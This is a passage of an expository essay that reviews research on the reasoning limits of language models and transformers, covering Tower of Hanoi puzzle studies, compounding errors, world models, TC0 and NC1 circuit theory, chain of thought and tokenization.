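Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni responded to the challenge in *Nature* in 2023 by training a small transformer on many tiny artificial languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others are instructions. If "dax" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "dax blicket" means three red discs. For each language, the network saw a few phrases with their meanings and then had to interpret a new phrase containing a colour word it had seen only on its own. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, as a language model's do during in-context learning. People with no such training got about 81% of a similar test right. Lake and Baroni reported that their best network was perfectly systematic.

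Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the same network on phrases that Lake and Baroni had not used. One language, translated into English, had the instructions "A surround B", which means A B A, "A thrice", which means A A A, and "X after Y", which means Y followed by X. Suppose the network has seen "blue" only by itself. The phrase "red surround blue after blue thrice" then means blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. Across versions of the language with different words and colours, the network gave this answer 46% of the time, or 70% if answers based on another way of grouping the words also count. Yet it had succeeded with "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which differs by one word. Of 100 randomly generated phrases, it got 51 right in every version and 25 wrong in every version.

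The network also did better with some colours than with others. On the same phrase, it was right 62% of the time when green was the colour it had seen only on its own, but 16% of the time when that colour was yellow. A person who understands "surround" can use it with any colour. The network also could not apply a rule outside the range of lengths it had practised. The instructions in its training languages all produced between two and eight discs. It could learn a word for repeating a disc three times, but not a word for repeating it nine times or for leaving it as a single disc.

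These results refute the claim that this network is perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new phrases, though it is hard to believe that people would manage "three times" and not "nine times". The implications for language models are less clear, because the network was small and was trained only on a handful of words. GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but that model dates from 2023. Goodale and Mascarenhas's experiment still gives us reason to suspect language models, because it shows that a network can learn a rule well over the lengths in its training data and fail just outside them.

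### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, looked for something similar in reasoning models. They work at Apple, and several of them had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. They chose four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. The best known is Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs with the largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, one moves the n − 1 smaller discs out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take at least

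2^n − 1 moves

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three discs, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to change places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long chains of thought, usually over 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both scored zero on the hardest. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. They wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, until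 they neared the size at which they started to fail. Then they wrote less, although they were well below their output limit.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so the models only had to follow it. The models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. This surprised the researchers, because following a method should take much less work than finding one. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps, and questioned whether the models could reason in a general way.

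The models' performance also varied oddly between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few solutions to larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web. If they are right, the model's skill depended on familiarity with the puzzle, as the small network's did.

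### What the replies got right

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the experiment's design. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, noticed that Apple had included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. This was a mistake, and the revised Apple paper leaves those puzzles out. The models' failures with three pairs still count, because that puzzle can be solved.

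Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens or stopped early to avoid running out. In someone else's attempt to repeat the experiment, a model had written "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The token limit cannot explain the collapse, because at about 10 tokens a move, the 64,000 tokens available were enough for 12 discs, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine. Stopping early is a better explanation, but the moves listed up to that point would then be correct. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight discs the models typically made an illegal move or other error around move 40 of 255.

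When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were too few trials for a reliable success rate. The models may have been recalling a program, since many textbooks include one. Apple found that giving a model the method did not help, and Lawsen found that the models already had the method. Despite the papers' opposing titles, both results suggest that models have trouble carrying out a long procedure.

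Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently once there were about eight discs. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse and often moved discs back and forth endlessly. So Apple was right that the length of the answer was not the main cause of the failures.

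The result on River Crossing was the opposite. With a boat for four, the model reliably got 100 pairs across. This task is easy despite its length, because a simple routine works for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross and one pair comes back, so everyone is always with their own agent, and 100 pairs need 99 crossings over and 98 back. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences work. The model's success with 197 easy crossings shows that it could repeat a simple rule for a long time. In Tower of Hanoi, it has to keep track of an arrangement that changes with every move, which makes mistakes much more likely.

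### How quickly do errors compound?

Yann LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that language models face a problem of this sort with every long answer. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

However small e is, this shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concluded that all systems that produce one token after another have this flaw, and that fixing it requires a different design.

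The same formula applies to the moves of a puzzle. If a solver gets each move right with a fixed probability, and one mistake ruins the solution, its chances of solving the puzzle are as follows.

| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
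| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

Each extra disc roughly squares the probability of success. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves the puzzle 77% of the time with eight discs, 60% with nine and 36% with ten. With 12 discs it almost always fails, even though it understands the puzzle just as well.

A sudden drop is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a rule, although Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) treat it as good evidence in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty, and all six failed at the higher levels of some puzzles. GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of cases overall, and Gemini 3 Pro in more than 70%. Utsho and colleagues assume that a system that follows an algorithm would get worse gradually, whereas one that relies on rules of thumb would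 fail abruptly. But they also calculate that small errors at each step produce a sharp collapse, so a system that follows an algorithm with occasional errors would fail abruptly too.

A fixed rate of mistakes doesn't fully account for Apple's results, though, and this is the point on which they are hardest to dismiss. A model that typically goes wrong around move 40 with eight discs gets roughly 97.5% of its moves right. At that rate it would solve the five-disc puzzle less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved it. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, but after move 100 with ten. So the models became less reliable per move in some of the larger puzzles, perhaps because they reasoned less.

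Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that LeCun's kind of formula fits badly. They ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, covering eight repetitive tasks such as reversing lists and multiplying. In their account, a transformer's attention falls slightly on irrelevant tokens, these small errors add up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate r, and the other is the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. If there are two such directions, the accuracy on a task of length c is

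1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

If a model is right 63% of the time at 250 steps, this formula predicts 99.8% accuracy at 100 steps and 6% at 1,000. If errors were independent, the figures would be 83% and 16%. Under Raju and Netrapalli's formula, accuracy therefore stays near 100% for longer and then falls more steeply.

In their version of Tower of Hanoi, the prompt always had ten discs with shuffled labels and gave a rule for which disc to move, based on the move's number in binary. For example, move 6 is 110 in binary, and its rightmost 1 is in the second place from the right, so the second-smallest disc moves. The models only had to apply this rule, and their accuracy fell along the predicted curve as the number of requested moves increased. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many patterns, so the good fit alone is modest support for the explanation. A multiplication experiment supports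 it better. When prompted to label every digit with its place, which should help attention find the right digit, Gemini 2.5 Flash became more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro without labels.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fit once they prescribed a method. If they are right, switching methods is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind than a slip in a long list of moves is. A child who has learnt to add in columns uses the same method however many digits the numbers have.

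### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

LeCun's formula also assumes that mistakes can't be corrected. People make mistakes when adding up a long bill too, but they check their work. If a model gets one move in 1,000 wrong but corrects nine out of ten mistakes, only one move in 10,000 stays wrong, and its chance of solving the ten-disc puzzle rises from 36% to 90%. In ordinary writing, many tokens would also work equally well, so a poor word choice seldom ruins an answer.

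*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, shows that error correction can keep a model accurate over a very long task. Software split Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs into more than a million single moves. For each move, it collected answers from a model until one answer was far enough ahead in the vote, discarding any that seemed unreliable. The system made every move correctly. Simple majority voting helps explain why this works. If single answers are right 99.9% of the time and mistakes are independent, a majority of five is wrong about once in 100 million moves, so the whole solution succeeds about 99% of the time, compared with almost never without voting.

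Voting does not help if a model makes the same mistake every time. The software also decided how to divide the task, and many real tasks don't come in such neat steps. Still, the result refutes the idea that a system built from language models must fail on long tasks. The autumn's mathematical proofs refute it too. If each of the 17 million lines in the first version of the Riemann proof had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, only about one attempt in 24 million would produce a faultless proof. Alpöge and Claude had a proof checker, so they could find and repair mistakes.

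It is less certain how well a model corrects itself without a checker or a vote. In Apple's recordings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the right answer to a moderately hard puzzle after trying wrong ones, which is a kind of correction. On the hardest puzzles, it tended to settle on an early wrong answer. The newer models that Lyu and colleagues tested also rarely recovered once an error had spread beyond one step.

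In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested two 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The task is like working out how a lamp is wired. Each rule flips the lamp when certain switches are on. The model is given some of the rules and 32 observations of the switches and the lamp. It has to work out what the known rules would have done in each observation, then find which three of the 12 switches make up the next hidden rule. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

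| Known rules | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | Claude Opus 4.8 alone | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Koplow and colleagues describe the failures as a collapse of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, but the task also requires a lot of exact calculation. About half of the known rules are active in each observation, so a solver has to make roughly 4,080 rule checks with 255 rules, against 240 with 15. If a solver made an error in one check per 1,000 on average, and any error made its answer wrong, it would succeed 79% of the time with 15 rules and 2% with 255. The models' scores were not far from this, so the drop needn't mean that they stopped understanding the problem.

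The results with code support this reading. The models wrote the programs themselves, and a program that finds the next rule almost every time must express the right method. Shojaee and colleagues refused to let models use tools, comparing them to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. That objection is reasonable for Tower of Hanoi, because the standard program is so widely available. It is weaker here because the rules were random and the task was unusual, although the programming techniques it requires are well known.

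Another experiment gives reason to doubt that models can correct their own errors. Koplow and colleagues had two small Qwen models solve a step with a program, then stopped them from running code and asked for the next step. The models could still see the program and had three chances to revise their answers, but they were right less than 1% of the time, and revising did not help. We wouldn't expect a person to run such a program reliably in their head, but a patient person could do it with pencil and paper and check the result. A chain of thought should give a model the same opportunity, but these small models did not make good use of it.

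Models show a similar decline on long practical tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) measures how well models operate a computer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and no model finished more than 10% of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes. Both models earned about half of the available credit when partial progress counted, so they often did much of a task without finishing it. Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, so compounding errors may not explain all of the decline. Both models are several months behind the best ones of late 2026.

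LeCun is right that uncorrected errors limit the length of exact procedure a model can carry out. But halving the error rate doubles that length, and checking can extend it much further. His argument therefore supports giving models tools and ways to check their work, but it is a weak reason to think that systems of this design can never be generally intelligent.

### Do a network's predictions fit one coherent world?

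A network can also be right in nearly every ordinary case without its answers fitting together. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The transformers proposed a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, but their turns did not fit together into a coherent street map.

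Vafa and colleagues tested this by comparing routes. Two routes that end at the same corner must allow the same onward journeys, because where a taxi can go next depends only on where it is. Routes that end at different corners must differ in some of the journeys they allow. The networks often broke both rules. When the researchers drew the map that best matched a network's predictions, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When detours were forced at about 1% of turns, these errors cut one network's success rate from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

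Networks trained on random routes through the city formed more coherent maps than those trained on efficient routes, probably because they had seen more of the turns that efficient routes leave out. The incoherence was therefore due at least partly to the training data, and doesn't show that transformers cannot learn a map.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula they found made no physical sense, and it changed when they used a different set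 of solar systems. The network had apparently learnt ways of continuing orbits that did not depend on a general law.

The experiment weakens Agüera y Arcas's argument that a good predictor of text must know a great deal about the world, because these networks predicted very well but had learned much less about their world than their accuracy suggested. Their failure to find Newton's law isn't by itself a sign of low intelligence. Johannes Kepler was clearly intelligent, and he described the planets' orbits accurately nearly 80 years before Newton published the law.

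Most of the networks in the two studies were small and purpose-built. The taxi networks were not trained on any text about streets, and they could not write a chain of thought to work out where they were. A language model learns from many descriptions of Manhattan, and it can state Newton's law because people have written it down. This training could make its picture of the world more coherent, or just add more separate pieces of knowledge. Vafa and colleagues also tested some language models. In 2024, several could solve simple puzzles about who sits where, but they often treated equivalent descriptions of a seating arrangement differently. In 2025, three commercial models that received examples of the forces in their prompts did not recover Newton's law either. All of these models are now at least a year old.

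The games in ARC-AGI-3 provide newer evidence, although they were designed for another purpose. A player relying on unconnected habits should get stuck on the later levels, so GPT-6 Astra must have had a fairly coherent picture of each game to finish the games as efficiently as it did. But the games are tiny compared with Manhattan, and nobody has yet checked whether Astra would make the same predictions from a position after reaching it in two different ways.

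## What does the transformer architecture rule out?

Better training might remove all the failures described so far, but some critics claim that the transformer design has limits no training can remove. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) presented mathematical results of this kind as a possible reason to look for other designs, and expressed doubt that the known workarounds would last. The theorems are sound, but the best-known ones apply only to a transformer that answers without writing anything else first.

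### How a transformer produces one token

The model turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and includes information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through the layers one after another. Each layer begins with attention, in which every position gathers information from itself and the positions before it. Position i gets a score s_ij for each of these positions j, which measures how relevant j is to it. A formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

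α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

If three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are roughly 80%, 10% and 10%. Position i then takes the weighted average of the information at those positions. Next, a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

A transformer computes all the positions in a layer at the same time, so no position can use another's result from that layer until the next one. GPT-3 had 96 layers. A longer document adds positions to each layer, but the number of layers stays the same. If every step of a calculation depends on the result of the step before, the model can run out of layers however many positions it has.

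This limit comes from the same property that makes training fast. A computer can process every position of a training text at once, which helps make it practical to train on trillions of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, suggest that any design equally easy to run in parallel will have similar limits, though they call this idea speculative.

### What a single pass can compute

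Merrill and Sabharwal used circuit theory to state the limit precisely. A circuit consists of simple gates that each output 0 or 1, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when their depth stays the same for inputs of any length and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

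Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers at once can compute only functions in TC0, as long as its numbers have limited precision. They allow each number a count of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. Twenty bits are enough to number a million positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain the basic idea of such proofs in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. A small circuit of fixed depth can carry out each operation in a layer, although the averaging in attention requires threshold gates. Joining these circuits gives a circuit for the whole model, and its depth is fixed because the number of layers is fixed.

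TC0 includes some fairly demanding problems, such as sorting a list and multiplying two numbers of any length. This theorem therefore cannot explain GPT-4's poor multiplication, which Quanta Magazine's article used as an example of the models' limitations. The cause may be the training instead.

Merrill and Sabharwal also state limits on the theorem. It rules out solving certain problems once inputs are long enough, but a transformer might still solve them at shorter lengths. It concerns exact solutions, so a model might be right most of the time even on long inputs. And it doesn't apply when a model can use its own earlier output, as every model with a chain of thought does.

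### Swapping five cups

Keeping track of cups as someone swaps them is probably outside TC0. Here are five cups, labelled A to E, after two swaps:

```
Start                   A B C D E
Swap places 1 and 2     B A C D E
Swap places 2 and 5     B E C D A
```

The same two swaps in the opposite order give E A C D B. Because the order matters, a solver can't just count the swaps of each kind. By contrast, when someone switches a lamp 1,000 times, only the number of switches matters, and threshold gates are good at counting.

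The obvious method is to make the swaps one at a time, which takes 1,024 steps for 1,024 swaps. A faster method is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, so that each pair becomes a single rearrangement, then keep combining the results in pairs until one is left. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps. But doubling the number of swaps adds another round, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for all lists.

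The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. In 1989 David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. If threshold circuits of fixed depth could track these rearrangements, they could solve everything in NC1, and the class of problems they can solve would be the same as NC1.

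Four cups are easier because a solver can break the problem into a few stages that require only counting and lookup, which TC0 can handle. The same mathematical difference between four and five explains why a general formula exists for fourth-degree equations but not for fifth-degree ones.

A large transformer might have enough layers for any list of swaps it is likely to be given. Suppose each round of the faster method takes four layers. A model with 96 layers could then complete 24 rounds, enough for about 16 million swaps. So if the five-cup problem lies outside TC0, no single model can succeed at every length, but a real model might still succeed at 1,000 swaps.

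### Is the limit proved?

As of early December 2026, nobody had proved that TC0 and NC1 are different. Two papers from November, *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), treat the difference as an assumption. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is even an open question whether TC0 equals P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. So mathematicians have not ruled out that fixed-depth threshold circuits could solve every problem in P, although hardly anyone believes they can.

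Separating TC0 from NC1 would require a proof that, at every constant depth, some problem in NC1 needs a number of threshold gates that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length n. Known results fall far short of this. For circuits of depth three, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) cites a lower bound of only about n^1.5 gates.

The autumn's breakthroughs did not close this gap. The proof that VP ≠ VNP is about circuits that add and multiply, and *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow, 2026) explains that it does not imply the corresponding result for ordinary circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. On 24 November OpenAI published a paper on matrix multiplication that also contained a result about ordinary circuits, apparently without the company noticing. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026),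 the model proved that checking whether all items in a list are different takes a number of steps that grows faster than the list. Ryan Williams of MIT said that researchers had regarded this kind of problem as essentially a black hole since the early 1970s. TC0 circuits are weaker than the circuits in that result, but a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ may still be a long way off, given that it took until now to show that a problem needs slightly more than proportional growth.

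Nearly all complexity theorists expect the two classes to be different, so the lack of a proof makes little practical difference. But without one, calling the five-cup limit a mathematical certainty overstates it.

### What writing adds

A chain of thought lets a model do more steps in sequence than one pass through its layers allows, because each token it writes goes back into the first layer as input. In the office of clerks, the last row's note goes back to the front, and the work passes through all 96 rows again. A model that writes down the arrangement of the cups after every swap only has to work out one swap at a time.

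He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ceiling of a Task* by training small transformers from scratch, most with four layers. One task was to combine up to 128 rearrangements of five objects, with each rearrangement drawn from a set of 60. Models that wrote out each intermediate result solved the task at every length. When the researchers erased the written steps just before the answer, the same models' accuracy fell to chance (1 in 60). Models that had learned to answer directly did well on short lists, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. With more layers, the collapse came at longer list lengths.

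He and colleagues also proved that, if NC1 is not contained in TC0, filler text of the same length cannot replace the written steps on this task, so the content of the steps matters, not just the extra time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports a similar experiment with five possible answers, in which transformers without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing.

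The number of written steps determines how much a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that, for an input of length n, writing a number of steps proportional to log n adds little. A number proportional to n is enough for the five-cup problem and every other task that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

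In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. For each step the machine takes, the transformer adds one token to its chain of thought, recording the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, uses attention to find the last time the head was there, and reads off the symbol written at that time.

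He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought of open-weight reasoning models on competition mathematics, and accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. These results fit the theory but are weaker evidence for it than the experiments with rearrangements. Nobody knows the largest number of these problems that a transformer could solve in a single pass. Also, a finished chain often states the answer, which a model can still find when the sentences are shuffled.

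### What training finds

All these theorems are about what some set of weights could compute, but training may not find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal studied what transformers can express and explicitly left open what they can learn.

Transformers can fail to learn even simple tasks that their architecture allows. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, failed at a task with just two steps. The text gave the birth years of three people, then said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth years of the second group, the models could only guess. A network with many layers can easily carry out two steps, so the architecture did not prevent the models from learning the task. Allen-Zhu attributes most failures of complex reasoning to flaws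 in the training data, such as too few examples of intermediate difficulty.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes a similar gap in much stronger models. It sorts tracking tasks into four levels, which correspond to four things a programmer can do with a variable:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Set a value once | let x = 4 |
| Replace a value | x = 4, later x = 2 |
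| Change a value using the old one | x = x + 3 |
| Exchange values between variables | swap x and y |

The leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels. On the other two they got worse as the number of changes increased, and they scored close to zero on the hardest problems. The paper also proves that an idealised transformer can solve every task on the third level in a single pass, so the limit on depth is a poor explanation for failures there. A model that writes out its steps could in principle solve the fourth level too. But the benchmark's problems have up to 64,000 changes, and if each took ten tokens to write down, the model would have to write 640,000 tokens. Small errors also compound over so many steps, and we would hardly expect people to finish such a task without a mistake either.

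### Designs that loop or keep a running memory

Engineers can also add sequential steps by changing the network, for example by sending the vectors through the same layers several times before producing a token. Millière and Rathkopf's example with the glow sticks and jars came from a model of this kind. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that such looped transformers can do whatever a chain of thought can do, with as many repetitions as the chain has steps, as long as no randomness is involved. They can do more than a chain of thought when the number of repetitions or steps grows only as log n. For example, a looped transformer could combine the swaps in pairs and handle 1,024 of them in at most a few dozen repetitions, while a written chain that makes one swap at a time needs 1,024 steps.

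Another way is to use a recurrent network, which keeps a memory and updates it with every token, much as a person watching the cups would. The number of successive steps grows with the length of the input. Older recurrent networks were slow to train because a computer had to process the tokens one after another. Researchers later simplified the updates so that the tokens could be processed in parallel during training, but this can bring the limit back. S4 and Mamba, two well-known designs of this type, fall within TC0, as transformers do.

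A newer design, Gated DeltaNet, can avoid the limit if its updates are strong enough. Leaving out the parts that fade old information and add new information, each token multiplies the memory by

I − β k kᵀ

where I leaves the memory unchanged, k is a vector that depends on the token, and β sets the strength of the update. Suppose the memory has two slots that contain a and b, and k is (1, −1)/√2. The slots then change to

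a − β(a − b)/2 and b + β(a − b)/2

If β is 1, both slots hold the average of a and b, so the order of the two values is lost. If β is 2, the two values swap slots. Some versions of Gated DeltaNet restrict β to at most 1. Versions that allow values up to 2 can track any finite set of states, including the arrangements of five cups.

Several current models are hybrids that combine such layers with ordinary attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. Hybrids had mixed results on the state-tracking benchmark. When the researchers trained small networks directly on the tasks, those with recurrent parts handled much longer inputs on the first three levels and had limited success on the fourth. Transformers failed on longer inputs even at the easiest level. But among open models with only ordinary pretraining, every design failed completely on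 the fourth level. Being able to express a solution did not help when training did little to reward learning it.

A design that is stronger in theory can be weaker at reasoning after training. Allen-Zhu compared designs after giving them all the same helpful extra component, and found that transformers could follow chains of links two to four times as long as recurrent networks could, without writing anything down. The recurrent networks stored about 40% more facts and had more than enough memory, but they made errors in compressing and retrieving information.

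### Letters and tokens

Some well-known mistakes come from a simpler feature of the design, the splitting of text into tokens. In 2024 people noticed that several chatbots said the word "strawberry" contained two r's. A model receives the word as one or a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and each token reaches the network as a code number that doesn't show the token's letters. The model has to learn the spelling from other text, such as dictionaries and spelling lists, and then count letters that aren't in its input.

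Numbers have the same problem. Some models split long numbers into groups of up to three digits from the left, so 8735 becomes 873 and 5, while 12735 becomes 127 and 35. Digits with the same place value then fall in different positions within their groups. In 2024 Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found that GPT-3.5 added much more accurately when commas forced it to group the digits from the right.

These errors are weak evidence against general intelligence. An adult who never learned to read can't say how many r's are in "strawberry" either, but may still be intelligent. A tester can also remove the effect of tokenization. If the word is written as s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, the model usually receives each letter separately, and a reasoning model can spell the word out this way before it counts. A model that still failed would have trouble with counting itself, which would be a more serious weakness.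 Splitting text into larger tokens saves computation, but it isn't essential to the transformer, since engineers have also built models that read individual characters or bytes.

### From one pass to general intelligence

The TC0 limit on tracking swaps applies to inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't by itself show that transformers lack an ability general intelligence needs. Tracking swaps seems important to general intelligence, since people can follow a shuffle and anyone reading a story has to remember who has what. But brains are finite too, and people lose track of a long shuffle.

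A person who answers immediately is also limited to a fairly small number of successive steps. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, while a person can recognise a picture or a word in about half a second. The brain must therefore do this in about 100 successive steps, close to the number of layers in GPT-3. Neurons and layers do different amounts of work, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that an intelligent system can produce quick answers in relatively few successive steps.

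The critics do have a point about what happens over a longer time. A person who watches the cups can update a mental picture after every swap without writing anything. In a transformer, the results of the last layer don't return to the first unless the model writes a token, so it has to write text to carry out more successive steps than its layers allow. This difference may make some kinds of thought require more computation, but it hardly counts as a lack of general intelligence if the model can write its notes in a few seconds. The notes come from the same network with the same weights, so they are less like outside help than a calculator is. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that has to answer directly to a student who fails a problem in her head but solves it with pen and paper.

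The results about P also make it hard for the argument to succeed in principle. If a computer could simulate a brain with a large but manageable number of operations per second of thought, as many neuroscientists assume, then some transformer with a long enough chain of thought could compute whatever the brain computes. But such expressivity results are no reason to expect that a real language model will do so. If simulating one second of thought took 10^15 operations, a model that wrote one token per operation at 100 tokens a second would need about 300,000 years.

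For a fair comparison with people, an architectural argument would have to prove that a transformer cannot do some necessary task well even with written notes and the tools people use, at lengths people can manage. The theorem about TC0 does not prove this, because it applies only to transformers working without written notes and only to sufficiently long inputs. A proof about how many tokens a task requires would be more promising. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention research that calculates how long a chain of thought must be for certain algorithmic problems. A proof that an everyday human task needed a chain of a trillion tokens would be a serious objection to this way of building a general intelligence.

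Even if a transformer could not do something alone, engineers could add other components, and an objection to pure transformers would not apply to the combined system. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* observes that a language model usually understands each event correctly but makes mistakes when combining them. It therefore adds a layer that tracks the state exactly, without changing the language model's weights.

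### A proof that human-like AI is intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue from the difficulty of finding the right program by learning from data, so their argument doesn't depend on transformers. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method. She has to find a program, no larger than a given size, that behaves as a person might. The program only has to be right somewhat more often than chance.

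Van Rooij and colleagues proved that this problem is intractable. An efficient general method for solving it would also give efficient solutions to every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. These include many scheduling and routing problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. If no such method exists, as is usually assumed, the resources needed for learning must eventually grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the situations. The researchers concluded that AI systems built in the near future will at best be "decoys" that look human-like but aren't.

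Michael Guerzhoy replied later in 2024 that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The theorem shows that no efficient method works for every possible pattern of behaviour, some of which are as hard to detect as a well-encrypted message. The engineer only has to learn the human pattern, and the proof doesn't show that this is one of the hard ones. Guerzhoy added that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that each learning method finds some patterns more easily than others, and that human patterns may be among the easier ones.

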